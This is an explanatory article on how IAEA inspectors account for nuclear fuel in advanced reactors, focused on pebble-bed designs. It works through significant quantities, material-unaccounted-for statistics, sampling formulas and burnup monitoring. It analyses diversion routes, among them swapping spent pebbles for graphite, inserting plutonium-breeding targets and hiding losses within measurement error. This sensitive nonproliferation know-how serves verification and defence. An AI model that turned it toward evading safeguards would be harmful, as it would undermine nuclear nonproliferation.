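# Safeguarding advanced reactors whose fuel cannot be counted item by item

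## How do inspectors account for the fuel in an ordinary reactor?

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Most states accept these checks as parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. At an ordinary power reactor, the work is largely bookkeeping. The fuel comes in large metal assemblies, each with a serial number, so inspectors can compare the assemblies on site with the operator's list. Companies in several countries are now developing reactors whose fuel inspectors cannot check this way. Some use hundreds of thousands of small fuel spheres, some dissolve their fuel in molten salt, and some arrive with a core that nobody will open for years.

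### What safeguards are meant to detect

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for a state without nuclear weapons, the state declares all its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors verify the declaration. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) lists three objectives for such a state: detecting diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Diversion means removing material from peaceful use for explosives or for unknown purposes. A reactor operator could also produce undeclared plutonium by irradiating uranium targets in the core and then removing them, without touching the declared fuel. A fuel count would miss this, so inspectors also examine the plant's design and how the operator runs it.

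IAEA safeguards treat the government itself as the adversary, with the plant's staff on its side. A national regulator is concerned with a thief or saboteur, who may well be an employee. *Advanced Reactor Safeguards* (Garrett, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) compares the two regimes and describes the consequences of this difference. An operator guarding against theft can rely on fences, guards and a rule that nobody handles fuel alone. The IAEA can rely on none of these, since a state that wanted to divert fuel could order the guards to stand aside. Its inspectors therefore make their own measurements and install their own cameras. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks that a licensee's system meets the rules and does not generally measure the fuel. The NRC can revoke a plant's licence, whereas the IAEA can only report what it finds to its member states or to the UN Security Council.

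The term "safeguards" can be confusing because the NRC calls its own regime "domestic safeguards". The accounting part of that regime is material control and accounting, the operator's system for detecting theft or loss. The NRC and IAEA regimes rely on some of the same records, since a state's declarations to the IAEA usually start from the operator's accounts. But a method that can detect theft may be useless against a state that controls the operator, and much of the recent technical work on advanced reactors comes from US laboratories focused on theft. When Garrett and colleagues wrote, the IAEA was not applying safeguards at any US power reactor, but a reactor of US design exported to a state without nuclear weapons would come under IAEA safeguards.

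### How much, and how soon

Safeguards agreements call for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" but don't define "timely" or "significant". According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an IAEA advisory group of technical experts spent several years on the problem and submitted numbers in 1977. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for losses in processing and machining. A timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity.

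| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month if unirradiated, three months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 | One month if unirradiated, three months in irradiated fuel |
| High-enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if unirradiated, three months in irradiated fuel |
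| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals track estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, because the state must first separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months, mostly for further enrichment. These figures assume that the necessary plants already exist and that the state has rehearsed the process.

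The goals are less rigid than the table suggests. The IAEA's 2001 glossary set them for states where the agency had not yet ruled out undeclared material and activities, and allowed longer intervals elsewhere. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states had remained in peaceful activities that year. Under the 2022 glossary, which no longer lists fixed goals of this kind, planners set detection times along each path a state might take to a weapon. The quantities have not changed, and the threshold between uranium classes is still 20 percent enrichment. Several advanced reactors will use uranium just below that threshold, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). The IAEA puts this fuel in the same class as the 4 or 5 percent material in today's reactors, although 75 kg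 of uranium-235 is contained in about 380 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent and about 1,670 kg at 4.5 percent.

### From the delivery lorry to the storage pool

The light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, is the most common type of power reactor and the easiest to inspect. Its fuel is uranium oxide in sealed metal rods, bundled into assemblies about four metres long. A large pressurised-water reactor, the more common light-water type, holds roughly 200 assemblies. Such a plant is called an item facility because all its nuclear material stays in discrete units that remain intact while they are there. Inspectors can therefore use item accounting, which means counting the units, identifying them and checking that nobody has altered them.

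Fresh fuel assemblies arrive with serial numbers and declared weights of uranium and uranium-235. Inspectors match the numbers to the shipping records and test a random selection with non-destructive assay, which uses radiation to estimate the nuclear material in an assembly without taking the assembly apart. One instrument, a collar that fits around the assembly, sends in neutrons from a small source and counts the neutrons that come back in quick bursts when uranium-235 atoms split. It can show that the rods hold real fuel of about the declared enrichment.

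The reactor shuts down for refuelling about every twelve to eighteen months. The crew takes off the vessel's lid, floods the space above it, and moves a large batch of assemblies under water. Chirayath (2019), in *Progress in the Safeguards Approaches for the Molten Salt Reactors*, points out that it helps inspectors that refuelling is infrequent and takes place in an open vessel. For a few weeks, they can look down through clear water and check the core against the operator's loading map.

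Once the lid goes back on, nobody can see the fuel, so the inspectors rely on containment and surveillance. Containment is a structure, such as a vessel, wall or cask, that prevents undetected access to material. Surveillance is observation by an inspector or by a recording device such as a camera. The inspectors also use IAEA seals, which are tamper-indicating devices placed so that nobody can get into a container without breaking either the seal or the container. Some seals are loops of optical fibre with electronics that log every opening. If the seals are intact and the cameras show no unexplained movement, the inspectors have continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them keep relying on an earlier verification.

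Continuity of knowledge makes an annual inventory possible while the reactor runs. Refuellings are eighteen months apart, so in some calendar years the core is never opened. In those years the inspectors verify all the fuel outside the vessel, confirm that the seal on the core has held, and carry forward the list of assemblies from the last loading. They check the core itself, by eye and with instruments, when it is next opened.

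As the reactor runs, uranium-235 in the fuel burns away and some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. The operator calculates both changes from the energy the reactor has produced and records them as nuclear loss and nuclear production. Nobody weighs the plutonium in a spent assembly, and the recorded figure could be several percent off. The accounts would still balance, because the same figure stays with the same numbered assembly as it moves from the core to the pool and eventually off the site.

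Inspectors count the spent assemblies in the storage pool and view them from above with a device that detects the faint blue Cerenkov glow irradiated fuel produces in water, which a steel dummy would lack. Underwater detectors can measure gamma rays and neutrons from an individual assembly, and a newer tomographic instrument can reveal a single missing rod. Between visits, cameras record activity at the pool and along the route out of it.

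A state would have to take two typical pressurised-water assemblies of spent fuel to obtain a significant quantity of plutonium. Each starts with about 450 to 500 kg of uranium, and plutonium makes up about 1 percent of the heavy metal in ordinary spent fuel, so each holds 4.5 to 5 kg of plutonium. Assemblies for boiling-water reactors, the other light-water type, are smaller, with perhaps 180 kg of uranium, so it would take four or five. For fresh fuel at 4.5 percent enrichment, a significant quantity is about four pressurised-water assemblies. These figures are rough, but even if they were off by a factor of two, a significant quantity would still be a handful of very large objects. Each spent assembly weighs more than half a tonne and would give a lethal dose to anyone who stood beside it unshielded. Removing two takes a crane, a heavy cask and several hours in front of the cameras, and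 it leaves two empty positions in the rack.

A careful diverter would fill those positions with dummies, and here random measurement alone is weak. The IAEA calculates the number of items to test, n, out of a population N as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion and D is the number of items a diverter would have to falsify to obtain the goal amount. Take a pool of 1,000 pressurised-water assemblies, so that D is 2. A 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the two dummies requires measuring 684 assemblies. A 50 percent chance requires 293, and even 20 percent requires 106. Few operators would welcome the 684. Quick checks that cover every item, such as the count and the Cerenkov view, have to carry much of the load, together with the seals and cameras that spare inspectors from repeating what they have already verified.

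But cameras can fail when the lights go out, and workers sometimes break seals by accident. Under the IAEA's rule, a surveillance anomaly does not in itself show that material is missing, and inspectors verify the material to find out. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) likewise treats accountancy as the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as complements. This works at a light-water reactor because, if a camera fails for a month, inspectors can recount the fuel in the pool and, in the last resort, wait for the reactor lid to come off.

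Inspectors cannot wait for the lid to come off at one common type of reactor, Canada's CANDU, because it refuels at full power, a few short bundles at a time, and its core is never opened. *Safeguards by design*, by Whitlock, Newton and Lee, recounts how engineers, with Canadian support, began building monitors into the standard plant in the late 1970s to follow the fuel where inspectors could not. Detectors near the core register a recognisable sequence of radiation peaks during refuelling. In a typical sequence shown by Chirayath, one peak appears when the refuelling machine removes the channel plug, another when it removes the shield plug, and four more as four pairs of spent bundles come out. Other counters tally the bundles on their way to the storage bay. Item accounting can therefore work without direct access, provided that the fuel still moves as whole bundles along a known path.

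### When the material has to be measured

Plants that make or reprocess fuel have no such units to count. They are bulk facilities, which hold material as powder, liquid or gas, or as large numbers of small pieces without individual identities. Inspectors divide them into material balance areas, defined zones for which somebody accounts for everything that enters, leaves or is present. The measuring takes place at key measurement points, such as an input tank or a product store. At the end of each period the operator closes the balance by calculating the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

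MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of additions, Y the sum of removals and PE the physical inventory at the end. The first three terms give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be present, and the last is the amount the operator found. At an item facility MUF should be zero, and any other value points to a mistake or diversion. At a bulk facility it is almost never zero, even when no material is missing, because each term has measurement error. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters as holdup, which operators mostly have to estimate from models.

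The test is therefore whether MUF is larger than measurement error would explain. Write each measured quantity as its true value plus an error. If nothing is missing, the true values cancel and MUF consists only of the four errors, added and subtracted. The variance of a sum or difference of independent errors is the sum of their variances, since the minus signs disappear on squaring. The standard deviation of MUF, called sigma MUF, then follows from

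σ²(MUF) = σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE)

Independence is a generous assumption. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, insisted on keeping random and systematic errors apart, because the two propagate differently. Suppose a plant receives 100 batches of 10 kg of plutonium and measures each with a random error of 1 percent and a systematic error, the same for every batch, of 0.5 percent. The random errors partly cancel and contribute √100 × 0.1 kg, or 1 kg, to the uncertainty of the total. The systematic error never cancels within the total and contributes 100 × 0.05 kg, or 5 kg. The smaller percentage does five times the damage, and taking more measurements with the same miscalibrated instrument will not help. (If that instrument also measures what leaves the plant, some of the bias drops out of the difference between X and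 Y, and a full calculation includes terms for such correlations.)

How small must sigma MUF be? Inspectors have to choose an alarm threshold. Setting it at 1.645 sigma means that an honest plant will exceed it 5 percent of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. Now let a quantity M go missing. The measured MUF will scatter around M instead of zero, and it will exceed the threshold 95 percent of the time only if M lies a further 1.645 sigma above it. Hence

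M = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

For M equal to 8 kg of plutonium, sigma MUF must be no more than about 2.4 kg. A false alarm rate of 1 percent, which the IAEA now gives as a typical choice, would lower that limit to 2.0 kg. Chirayath's lecture compares three sigma with one significant quantity, which is a considerably laxer test. If the alarm threshold is set at three sigma and three sigma equals 8 kg, measurement error will put half of all 8 kg losses below the threshold.

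Plants that handle a lot of plutonium cannot get sigma down to 2.4 kg. The IAEA's benchmark for closing a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant is a relative uncertainty of 1 percent, so sigma passes 2.4 kg once the balance covers about 240 kg of plutonium. A plant that processed 5,000 kg a year and closed its balance annually would have a sigma of 50 kg. The test would then catch the loss of 8 kg about 7 percent of the time, barely above its false alarm rate of 5 percent. Monthly balances would bring sigma down to about 4 kg each, which is still too high, and a diverter could take a little every month. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF, meaning that the records are truthful but the missing material falls within the measurement error. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology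 concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. The figures above support his conclusion for accountancy alone, but in practice inspectors also use other measures. For the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, Whitlock and colleagues note, the IAEA began work in the late 1980s on a tailored system of unattended monitors and automatic sampling, alongside the plant's own design and construction.

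The pool of 1,000 assemblies contains about 4,500 kg of plutonium. If inspectors had to measure that amount, even a 1 percent error would give a sigma of 45 kg, more than five significant quantities. They count numbered assemblies instead, so the uncertainty is zero as long as the assemblies are what they appear to be.

### Four designs that break the count

Item accounting at a light-water reactor requires that each fuel unit has an identity, the fuel stays in discrete units, inspectors can reach the units at reasonable intervals, and the plant stays in one place under one state's declarations. Four families of advanced reactor each fail to meet one of these conditions.

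The fuel in a pebble-bed reactor is a large stock of graphite-coated spheres, called pebbles, each about the size of a billiard ball. They drop through the core, often several times, and have no serial numbers. A machine can count the pebbles, but no one can identify individual ones, so Garrett and colleagues call the fuel "quasi-bulk". Inspectors have accounted for it by combining item counting with bulk accounting.

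A liquid-fuel molten salt reactor has no separate fuel items to count. The uranium is dissolved in hot salt that circulates through the core, pumps and heat exchangers, and plutonium forms and moves within the same liquid. The name "molten salt reactor" is often used loosely to include reactors in which the salt is only the coolant and the fuel stays solid. Kairos Power, a Californian company, is developing one that cools fuel pebbles with fluoride salt. For an inspector, that plant belongs with the pebble-bed reactors because its uranium is in the pebbles, not the salt.

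Inspectors cannot access the fuel in a sealed long-life core for many years, even if it consists of ordinary numbered assemblies, because the operator does not open the core during that time. They therefore have to rely on continuity of knowledge for far longer than eighteen months, and they have no early chance to recount the fuel if a seal fails.

A transportable microreactor has no fixed location. A factory loads the fuel and ships the reactor to its site, which may be in another country. The people who could have seen the core open may therefore work under a different safeguards agreement from those who must later verify its contents.

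## How can hundreds of thousands of unmarked pebbles be accounted for?

Much of the published work on accounting for pebbles concerns the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor (PBMR), a helium-cooled design that a South African company, PBMR (Pty) Ltd, hoped to start up in 2018. South Africa dropped the project in 2010, before construction began. By then its engineers had specified the fuel handling in enough detail for safeguards specialists to test their ideas with actual numbers.

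### From the drum to the storage bin

A PBMR pebble is a graphite ball 6 cm across that weighs about 200 g and contains 9 g of uranium. The uranium is in roughly 15,000 TRISO particles, which are oxide kernels half a millimetre wide, each coated in thin shells of carbon and silicon carbide. The shells hold in the radioactive products of fission at high temperatures. They also make the uranium and plutonium difficult, though not impossible, to extract. In steady operation the fresh fuel would be 9.6 percent enriched, about twice the level in a light-water reactor.

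*Pebble Bed Modular Reactor Safeguards* (Boyer, Beddingfield and colleagues, 2010) describes the route a pebble would take. Fresh pebbles arrive in drums of up to 1,000. They enter the core at the top, sink slowly through it and drop out through one of three chutes at the bottom. There, the core unloading device puts the pebbles in single file and removes any broken, damaged or undersized ones. A radiation detector then separates fuel from plain graphite balls, which make up part of the core during start-up. A pneumatic tube lifts each fuel pebble back to the top of the reactor, where an instrument estimates its burnup, the energy it has yielded per tonne of original uranium. Pebbles below the target burnup return to the core, and the rest go to a storage bin. On average, a pebble passes through the core six times.

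At full power, the operator would load about 500 fresh pebbles a day and discharge as many spent ones. Another 2,900 a day would recirculate, or one every 30 seconds. The core holds about 452,000 pebbles, so each would spend about two and a half years there, at five months per pass. Ten bins, with room for about 620,000 spent pebbles each, could hold 34 years of discharge at full power. Radiation would keep people out of the bins, and nobody would see into the core during the plant's planned 40-year life.

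### How many pebbles make a significant quantity?

A single pebble is almost useless to a state that wants a bomb. Boyer and colleagues list the following contents for a pebble, which come from a computer model. The figures for the core are the average of those for fresh and spent fuel.

| Pebble | Uranium-235 | Plutonium | Pebbles per 75 kg of uranium-235 | Pebbles per 8 kg of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
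| Fresh | 0.864 g | none | 86,800 | – |
| In the core | 0.530 g | 0.077 g | 141,500 | 104,000 |
| Spent | 0.196 g | 0.154 g | 382,700 | 52,000 |

About 52,000 spent pebbles, weighing some 10 tonnes, would thus contain one significant quantity of plutonium. The reactor would need 104 days to discharge that many, so even a state that diverted every spent pebble as it came out would take slightly longer than the three months within which the IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect such a loss. The state could go faster by taking pebbles from a full bin, which would contain about 95 kg of plutonium, or nearly twelve significant quantities.

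Elsewhere in the same paper, Boyer and colleagues put the plutonium in a spent pebble at 0.12 g, so a significant quantity takes 66,700 pebbles, or 133 days of discharge. Ougouag, Gougar and Todd (2006) obtained the higher figure in a different calculation, in *Evaluation of the Strategic Value of Fully Burnt PBMR Spent Fuel*, by modelling an average pebble over six passes. In their model, each generation of fissions was about 3.5 percent larger than the last, whereas at steady power successive generations must be equal. They considered this imbalance harmless for assessing whether the IAEA could stop safeguarding spent pebbles altogether. After comparing their results with a properly balanced model from the designer, they gave a range of 0.12 to 0.16 g.

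Moses and Ehinger (2010), in *Supplemental Report on Nuclear Safeguards Considerations for the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor*, used the uranium and plutonium in the modelled pebble to infer a burnup of about 113 gigawatt-days per tonne. The designer's target was 90.8, so the pebble would have made about seven and a half passes instead of six. They thought its 0.154 g of plutonium was high even for that burnup, because the designer's own curve, extended that far, reaches only about 0.12 g. At the target burnup, they estimated that a significant quantity would take about 69,600 pebbles. Later Oak Ridge National Laboratory modelling of the same reactor gave 0.124 g per pebble (Kovacic, Gibbs and colleagues, 2023, *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting for Pebble Bed Reactors*). That figure is probably closer to the truth, but 0.154 g is the cautious choice for safeguards because it means a diverter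 would need fewer pebbles.

### Slabber's scheme and the "bulk-fuel reactor"

J. Slabber of PBMR (Pty) Ltd, the reactor's designer, proposed in 2004 to monitor every route that a pebble could take. *Nuclear Safeguards Considerations for the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor (PBMR)* (Durst, Beddingfield and colleagues, 2009) describes the scheme. Counters, or flow monitors, would register fresh pebbles going in, pebbles leaving the core or returning to it, spent pebbles going to storage, and samples sent for examination. Cameras would cover the fuel store, the reactor's service hatch and the discharge route. Seals would secure the drums, the hatches and the line out of the bins. The aim was what the IAEA calls dual containment and surveillance, in which two independent devices cover each plausible diversion path and no single fault or act of tampering can defeat both.

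Durst and colleagues, a team from several US national laboratories concerned with diversion by a state, thought the plan considerably more elaborate than anything at a light-water or CANDU plant, but they still found weaknesses in it. The counters can keep producing a balance if the cameras fail, but the cameras can't replace the counters because they cannot show whether a passing ball is spent fuel, plain graphite or a uranium target for making plutonium. A loss of main and emergency power might stop both. The plan also lacked an independent measurement to confirm that the balls in a bin were spent fuel. If the record had a gap, inspectors would have no proven way to re-establish what was there.

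Boyer and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, argued that the IAEA should create a new class of plant, the "bulk-fuel reactor". The agency's existing criteria covered light-water reactors, reactors that refuel while running, and other types. These criteria would require inspectors to identify individual fuel items and verify a random selection, which Boyer and colleagues considered impractical and unnecessary for pebbles. A pebble contains about as much uranium as one of the small pellets inside a light-water fuel rod. At the factories that make those pellets, inspectors check the mass of uranium rather than the identity of each pellet, and they accept that the material balance will not close exactly.

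Much of the argument depends on that tolerance. At an item facility, one missing unit is an anomaly that inspectors have to resolve, but a hundred missing pebbles would contain only about 15 g of plutonium, or 0.2 percent of a significant quantity. If pebble-bed reactors were a separate class of facility, an operator could report a small MUF and inspectors could judge it statistically. IAEA staff were still comparing these reactors with bulk plants in 2023. *A Safeguards Perspective on Pebble Bed Modular Reactors (PBMR)* (Méndez Torres, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison and describes keeping continuity of knowledge over thousands of moving pebbles as "a daunting task".

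### Where the inspectors would measure

The proposal makes the reactor a single material balance area. Durst and colleagues set out checks for each key measurement point within it.

| Place | Contents | Proposed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt area and fresh fuel store | Drums of new pebbles | Count and identify drums, weigh some, assay samples |
| Core | About 452,000 moving pebbles | Seals, cameras, pebble counters, independent power monitor, possibly samples |
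| Core outlet | Pebbles bound for five destinations | Pebble counters, seals, cameras, possibly samples |
| Spent fuel bins | Up to 620,000 pebbles each | Counter records, fill height, radiation |
| Graphite store | Balls without fuel | Fill height and radiation, to rule out hidden fuel |
| Broken-pebble store | Damaged fuel | Counter records, fill height, radiation |
| Hot cell (a shielded examination room) | Samples of irradiated fuel | Counter records, radiation |
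| Shipping area | Casks of spent fuel | Count and identify casks, measure radiation |

Fresh pebbles are easier to check on arrival because each contains little uranium. A significant quantity of uranium-235 fills 87 drums, and the plant would receive about 183 drums a year. If the state replaced the pebbles in 87 of those drums with graphite balls, inspectors who assayed five drums would have a 90 percent chance of finding a false one, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. At the light-water storage pool with 1,000 assemblies, the same assurance required 684 measurements. If the state instead took the same amount of uranium by removing some pebbles from every drum, each drum would lose nearly half its uranium, which an assay should reveal.

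The core outlet is much harder to safeguard because a pebble can go from there back to the core or to a spent fuel bin, the graphite store, the broken-pebble store or the hot cell, and a diverter could misuse any of these paths. Broken pebbles deserve particular attention because some leave the core early, and Ougouag and colleagues noted that such partly burnt fuel probably has more strategic value than fully spent fuel. Durst and colleagues wanted inspectors to check all these stores on the same visit, so that the operator could not move pebbles between them to cover a shortage. Inspectors would also have to trace the transfer pipes before start-up, while people could still reach them.

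### Counting pebbles

The number balance uses the MUF equation with pebbles in place of kilograms. Inspectors cannot count the pebbles in the core, so they infer the number from the pebbles loaded and discharged. The 2,900 daily recirculations cancel out because those pebbles return to the core. Miscounts, broken pebbles and failed counters can leave a discrepancy. Durst and colleagues reported that the duplicate counters at HTR-10, a small Chinese test reactor with about 28,000 pebbles, did not quite agree.

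They regarded this as a serious flaw, since small errors would accumulate over 40 years. However, the errors involve little plutonium. At 500 pebbles a day, the reactor discharges 182,500 a year. A counting bias of 0.1 percent would misstate that total by about 183 pebbles, which contain 28 g of plutonium. If the bias never changed, it would add up to 7,300 pebbles over the plant's 40-year life, or about 1.1 kg of plutonium, a seventh of one significant quantity.

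A greater weakness is that counting pebbles does not verify what is inside them. A state could replace 52,000 spent pebbles in a bin with graphite balls without changing the count. It could also feed in target pebbles made for breeding plutonium. Boyer and colleagues cite a calculation by Herring and others that 20,000 such targets would yield 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. They would amount to 11 percent of a year's fresh fuel and could pass in and out of the reactor as ordinary pebbles. If they filled 20 of the year's 183 drums, inspectors would have to assay 20 drums for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that held targets. Drum checks would miss any targets brought in by an undeclared route.

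### Measuring what the pebbles contain

The bulk balance is meant to account for the nuclear material in the pebbles. Inspectors would weigh drums of fresh fuel and measure the uranium-235 in them with a neutron instrument. They would estimate the material in the core from the reactor's power record, the number of pebbles and a computer code that calculates how the fuel changes as it burns. To estimate the plutonium in a spent fuel bin, they would infer the number of pebbles from the volume they fill and multiply it by the average plutonium in each.

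That average is the weakest part of the accounting. When Durst and colleagues wrote, no available instrument had proved suitable for verifying spent PBMR pebbles, and nobody had tested the burnup codes thoroughly against real PBMR fuel. Over a full bin, the difference between 0.12 and 0.16 g per pebble adds up to 25 kg, or three significant quantities. Boyer and colleagues accepted that the bulk balance would have a larger MUF than the number balance.

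Checking the fill height is a simpler way to detect a large removal. The design included a vertical tube in the spent fuel bins for a radiation detector, which could locate the top of the pile. Durst and colleagues wanted similar tubes in the bins for graphite and broken pebbles. In a straight-sided bin, removing 52,000 of 620,000 pebbles would lower the surface by more than 8 percent of the full height. The 3.3-sigma rule would allow a standard error of about 2.5 percent of that height. If the state took the same number evenly from ten full bins, each surface would fall by less than 1 percent. The standard error for each bin would then have to be about 0.8 percent or less, assuming independent errors.

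To turn a height into a number of pebbles, inspectors also need to know how tightly the pebbles pack. Moses and Ehinger give 64 percent as the upper limit for random packing in one large container. An error of one percentage point in the packing figure would change the estimate for a full bin by nearly 10,000 pebbles. Comparing the height with an earlier reading from the same bin avoids most of this error, provided that the pebbles have not settled between readings. Someone who removed pebbles could restore the level with graphite balls, so inspectors also have to use the detector to confirm that the pile gives off the radiation of spent fuel all the way up. In 2010, according to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA did not yet have the tools to re-verify such bins.

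### Combining the two balances

Boyer and colleagues proposed to combine the counting MUF and the bulk MUF "in quadrature", and expected the result to be lower than either. The plant could then run longer before inspectors had to do anything more. Durst and colleagues made the same claim for a composite MUF. As stated, it is a mathematical mistake. Let a be the standard deviation of the missing plutonium as estimated by counting, and b the standard deviation of the bulk estimate. Adding them in quadrature gives

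√(a² + b²)

which is always larger than a and larger than b. If a is 1 kg and b is 3 kg, the result is 3.2 kg.

A weighted average of the two estimates does have a smaller uncertainty. If counting suggests that an amount m₁ is missing and the bulk balance suggests m₂, the best average of two independent estimates is

m = w·m₁ + (1 − w)·m₂, where w = b² / (a² + b²)

and its standard deviation is

ab / √(a² + b²)

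If the uncertainty is 1 kg for counting and 3 kg for the bulk method, combining them gives an uncertainty of 0.95 kg, only 5 percent better than counting alone. The improvement reaches 29 percent if the two methods are equally precise, but Boyer and colleagues expected the bulk method to be less precise.

Averaging can also hide a diversion. Suppose that a state replaces spent pebbles containing 8 kg of plutonium with graphite balls. The number balance still closes, so m₁ is zero, while the bulk balance shows 8 kg missing. In the example above, counting gets 90 percent of the weight, so the average is 0.8 kg, which is less than its own standard deviation, and inspectors would see nothing wrong. They would do better to compare the two estimates, which differ by 8 kg. Quadrature is the correct formula for the uncertainty of a difference, and it gives a standard deviation of 3.2 kg. The difference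 is therefore 2.5 standard deviations, which exceeds the 1.645-sigma alarm threshold. Boyer and colleagues also argued that the two methods would cross-check each other, and this calculation supports that part of their case. The check is weaker to the extent that both methods depend on the same counters and burnup codes, because an error in those would affect both estimates.

### Emptying the core

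Boyer and colleagues suggested that if the cumulative MUF approached a significant quantity, the operator might have to shut the reactor down and clear the core. Inspectors could then recount the pebbles and measure them more accurately after they had cooled. One empty storage bin would hold the whole core.

How often this would happen depends almost entirely on the bulk balance. With a 0.1 percent counting bias, the discrepancy would take about 285 years to reach 52,000 pebbles. But the reactor discharges about 28 kg of plutonium a year, so a systematic uncertainty of 1 percent in the pebbles' plutonium content would add 0.28 kg a year to sigma MUF. After eight or nine years, sigma MUF would pass 2.4 kg, the most that still allows inspectors to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably. If the uncertainty were about 14 percent either way, the range Ougouag and colleagues gave, sigma MUF would pass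 that limit in about seven months.

Durst and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever clear a core for this reason. They thought the IAEA was unlikely to ask, given the cost and disruption, and that the operator and national authorities were unlikely to agree. Under their approach, inspectors would instead take samples from the core through the hot cell, compare the reactor's power with the position of its control rods, or place detectors outside the vessel to estimate how full it was. These methods are all indirect, and Durst and colleagues conceded that verifying the amount of fuel in the core would remain challenging.

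### Pebbles as pieces in a drum

Kovacic and colleagues start from US domestic rules, which address theft from a licensed plant. They consider pebbles discrete objects that people can see and machines can count and control, and therefore not true bulk material. Powder and solutions can leave an unknown amount of residue in every pipe, whereas an unbroken pebble is either there or not. They agree that there are too many pebbles for pure item accounting, so they propose treating each drum as a batch and recording the pebbles in it as "pieces".

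An earlier proposal by a researcher named Bueker for THTR, a German pebble-bed reactor, used drums of 1,000 pebbles as the accounting unit. Durst and colleagues preferred this to accounting for single pebbles, though they warned that it would not reveal irradiated targets inside a drum. The VP55 drum, a likely container for US plants, holds about 350 pebbles with 3 kg of uranium in total. If a drum arrives with its seal intact and the right serial number, the plant can enter the fuel factory's figures in its books without opening it. Pebbles in the reactor count as material in process. When spent pebbles leave for sealed canisters, the operator records the uranium lost and the plutonium produced. Each canister might hold 2,000 pebbles and about 248 g of plutonium. The plant can therefore count drums before the reactor and canisters after it as items, but in between it still depends on its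 counters and burnup measurements.

The batches are also close to the losses that a plant must be able to detect under US rules for moderately enriched material, though those rules may or may not apply to a pebble-bed reactor. The thresholds are 300 g of uranium-235, which is about 350 fresh pebbles or roughly one drum, and 200 g of plutonium, which is about 1,600 spent pebbles or roughly one canister. However, the theft of even one spent pebble matters, because a thief could use it in a dirty bomb without extracting any plutonium. Kovacic and colleagues put its radiation on a par with the two most dangerous categories of radioactive source. An IAEA inspector looking for 8 kg of plutonium could ignore a discrepancy of 183 pebbles, but a national regulator would have to treat it as 183 dangerous sources that might be missing.

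## How well have pebble counting and measurement worked in practice?

The operator of a pebble-bed reactor uses a burnup monitor to decide whether to send a pebble through the core again. Inspectors would also like to use the monitor's reading to estimate the plutonium in a spent pebble, which is the least certain figure in the bulk balance. Pebble-bed reactors have run only in Germany and China, so much of the evidence about these monitors comes from simulations and tests on small pieces of fuel.

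### How a burnup monitor works

The usual monitor counts gamma rays from fission products, the radioactive fragments left when atoms split. The most useful of these is caesium-137. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 produce almost the same amount of it per fission, and its half-life is 30 years, so little of it decays while the pebble is in use. The amount of caesium-137 in a pebble therefore indicates how many fissions have taken place there. Caesium-137 gives off gamma rays at 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A detector sorts the gamma rays by energy, and the size of the peak at that energy shows how much caesium-137 is present.

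Fuel at a light-water plant has usually cooled for five to ten years before anyone measures its burnup. A pebble reaches the monitor 100 to 200 hours after it leaves the active part of the core, when it still contains many short-lived fission products. McElroy, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Burnup Monitoring for Pebble Bed Reactor Systems*, describe the difficulties this causes. Iodine-132 has a gamma-ray peak only 6 keV from that of caesium-137, and among the detectors they considered, only high-purity germanium, which needs liquid-nitrogen cooling, could separate the two. Radiation at the pebble's surface can reach 10 sieverts an hour, several hundred thousand times the level that saturates a germanium detector. The background near the reactor may be just as intense. Stray neutrons also gradually damage the germanium, so without enough shielding an operator might have to replace detectors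 several times a year.

Each pebble must also be measured quickly. McElroy and colleagues, whose work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory mainly serves US domestic rules, allow less than 60 seconds per pebble. At the South African PBMR, about 3,400 pebbles a day would have left the core, including those due to recirculate, so a single monitor would have had 25 seconds for each.

The Oak Ridge team simulated a germanium detector six metres from the pebble, behind steel and a lead shield with a hole 4 mm across. The count rate in an unshielded detector at one metre would be about two billion a second. The distance and shielding cut this to about 92,000, which modern electronics can handle. The team expect such a monitor to determine burnup to within about 2 percent in 30 seconds.

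That would easily distinguish a pebble's early passes through the core, but burnup differs less between later passes. In the simulation, a pebble gains about 20 gigawatt-days per tonne on its first pass and only 5 on its seventh, when a 2 percent measurement error amounts to nearly 2 gigawatt-days per tonne. Burnup also varies among pebbles on the same pass. According to Kovacic and colleagues, pebbles that sink beside the graphite walls take 54 percent longer than the rest.

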